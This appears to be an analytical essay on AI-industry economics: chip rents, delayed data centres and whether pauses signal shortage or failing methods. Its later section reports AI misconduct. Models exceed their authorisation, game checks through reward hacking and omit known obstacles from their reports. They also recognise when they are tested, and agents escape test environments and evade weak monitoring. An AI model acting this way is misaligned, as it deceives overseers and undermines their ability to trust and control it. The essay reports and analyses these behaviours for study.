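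Prices help to distinguish a shortage from weak demand. If the industry builds fewer data centres next year and the rent for an AI chip rises from $2 an hour to $3, customers want more computing than companies can supply. If the rent falls to $1, customers have probably lost interest. The price of a million tokens is a poor substitute for chip rents because better software alone can lower it. After the November votes, The National Law Review reported early signs that working data centres and fully approved sites were becoming more valuable, which suggests a shortage. But the article is advice for developers and investors, and it was published too early to include any effect of the worst market losses.

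The final sign is what companies do with money they cannot spend as planned. If a town blocks a $2 billion data centre and the company applies to build it in the next county, the spending is only delayed. If the company instead cancels the chips and returns the cash to shareholders, the money has left AI. OpenAI's plans so far look like a delay, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company has put off its stock market listing until next year but is still seeking investment.

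Delays are expensive, however. If chips earn money for four years, $1 billion worth of them loses about $125 million in value during six months without power. A developer that withholds its best model also loses the revenue from it but still has to pay for computing. A long pause or shortage could therefore cause the financial trouble that the hypothesis predicts, even if the technology worked.

Greg Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told CBS News in September that fear about missing safeguards differs from fear of a bubble because it does not concern investment returns. But both fears can lead investors to sell the same shares, so share prices alone cannot show which was stronger.

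### When unreliability causes the pause

Safety pauses may also be evidence that current methods are insufficient. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because, the company said, the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Such faults can make a model unfit for use, however capable it is.

One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check, so the model can learn to pass without doing the task properly, which developers call reward hacking. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but much harder to check whether an agent respected the unstated limits of its job. A more capable agent also has more ways to cheat. If developers can't solve this problem, longer training could keep raising test scores without producing agents that companies trust to work alone. Developers would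 then fail to deliver much of what they have promised.

In August Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not always behave as intended. GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2, didn't clearly solve the problem. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Good test results are therefore harder to trust, because a model might behave better in a test than in real use.

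The counterargument is that this kind of misbehaviour is poor evidence that the methods are weak, because few people can do the work of an agent that finds unknown software flaws and escapes from a test environment. Developers can also limit what agents can access. During the September pause, OpenAI used its own agents to search for escape routes, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training within 11 days. Customers can still buy agents that work under supervision, and OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra safe enough to sell.

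This reply is convincing about capability but less so about trust. Blocking internet access works in training, but many customers want an agent that can use the internet, send emails and make payments. Earlier in 2026, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

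The length of future delays should help show whether developers are learning to control their models. If they are, the time between finishing a model and releasing it should stay at a few weeks or shrink. If each generation needs a longer delay than the last, or can be released only with less freedom to act, then current methods are failing to make AI reliable as fast as they make it capable. Companies that need revenue from unsupervised agents to pay for their data centres would suffer first.
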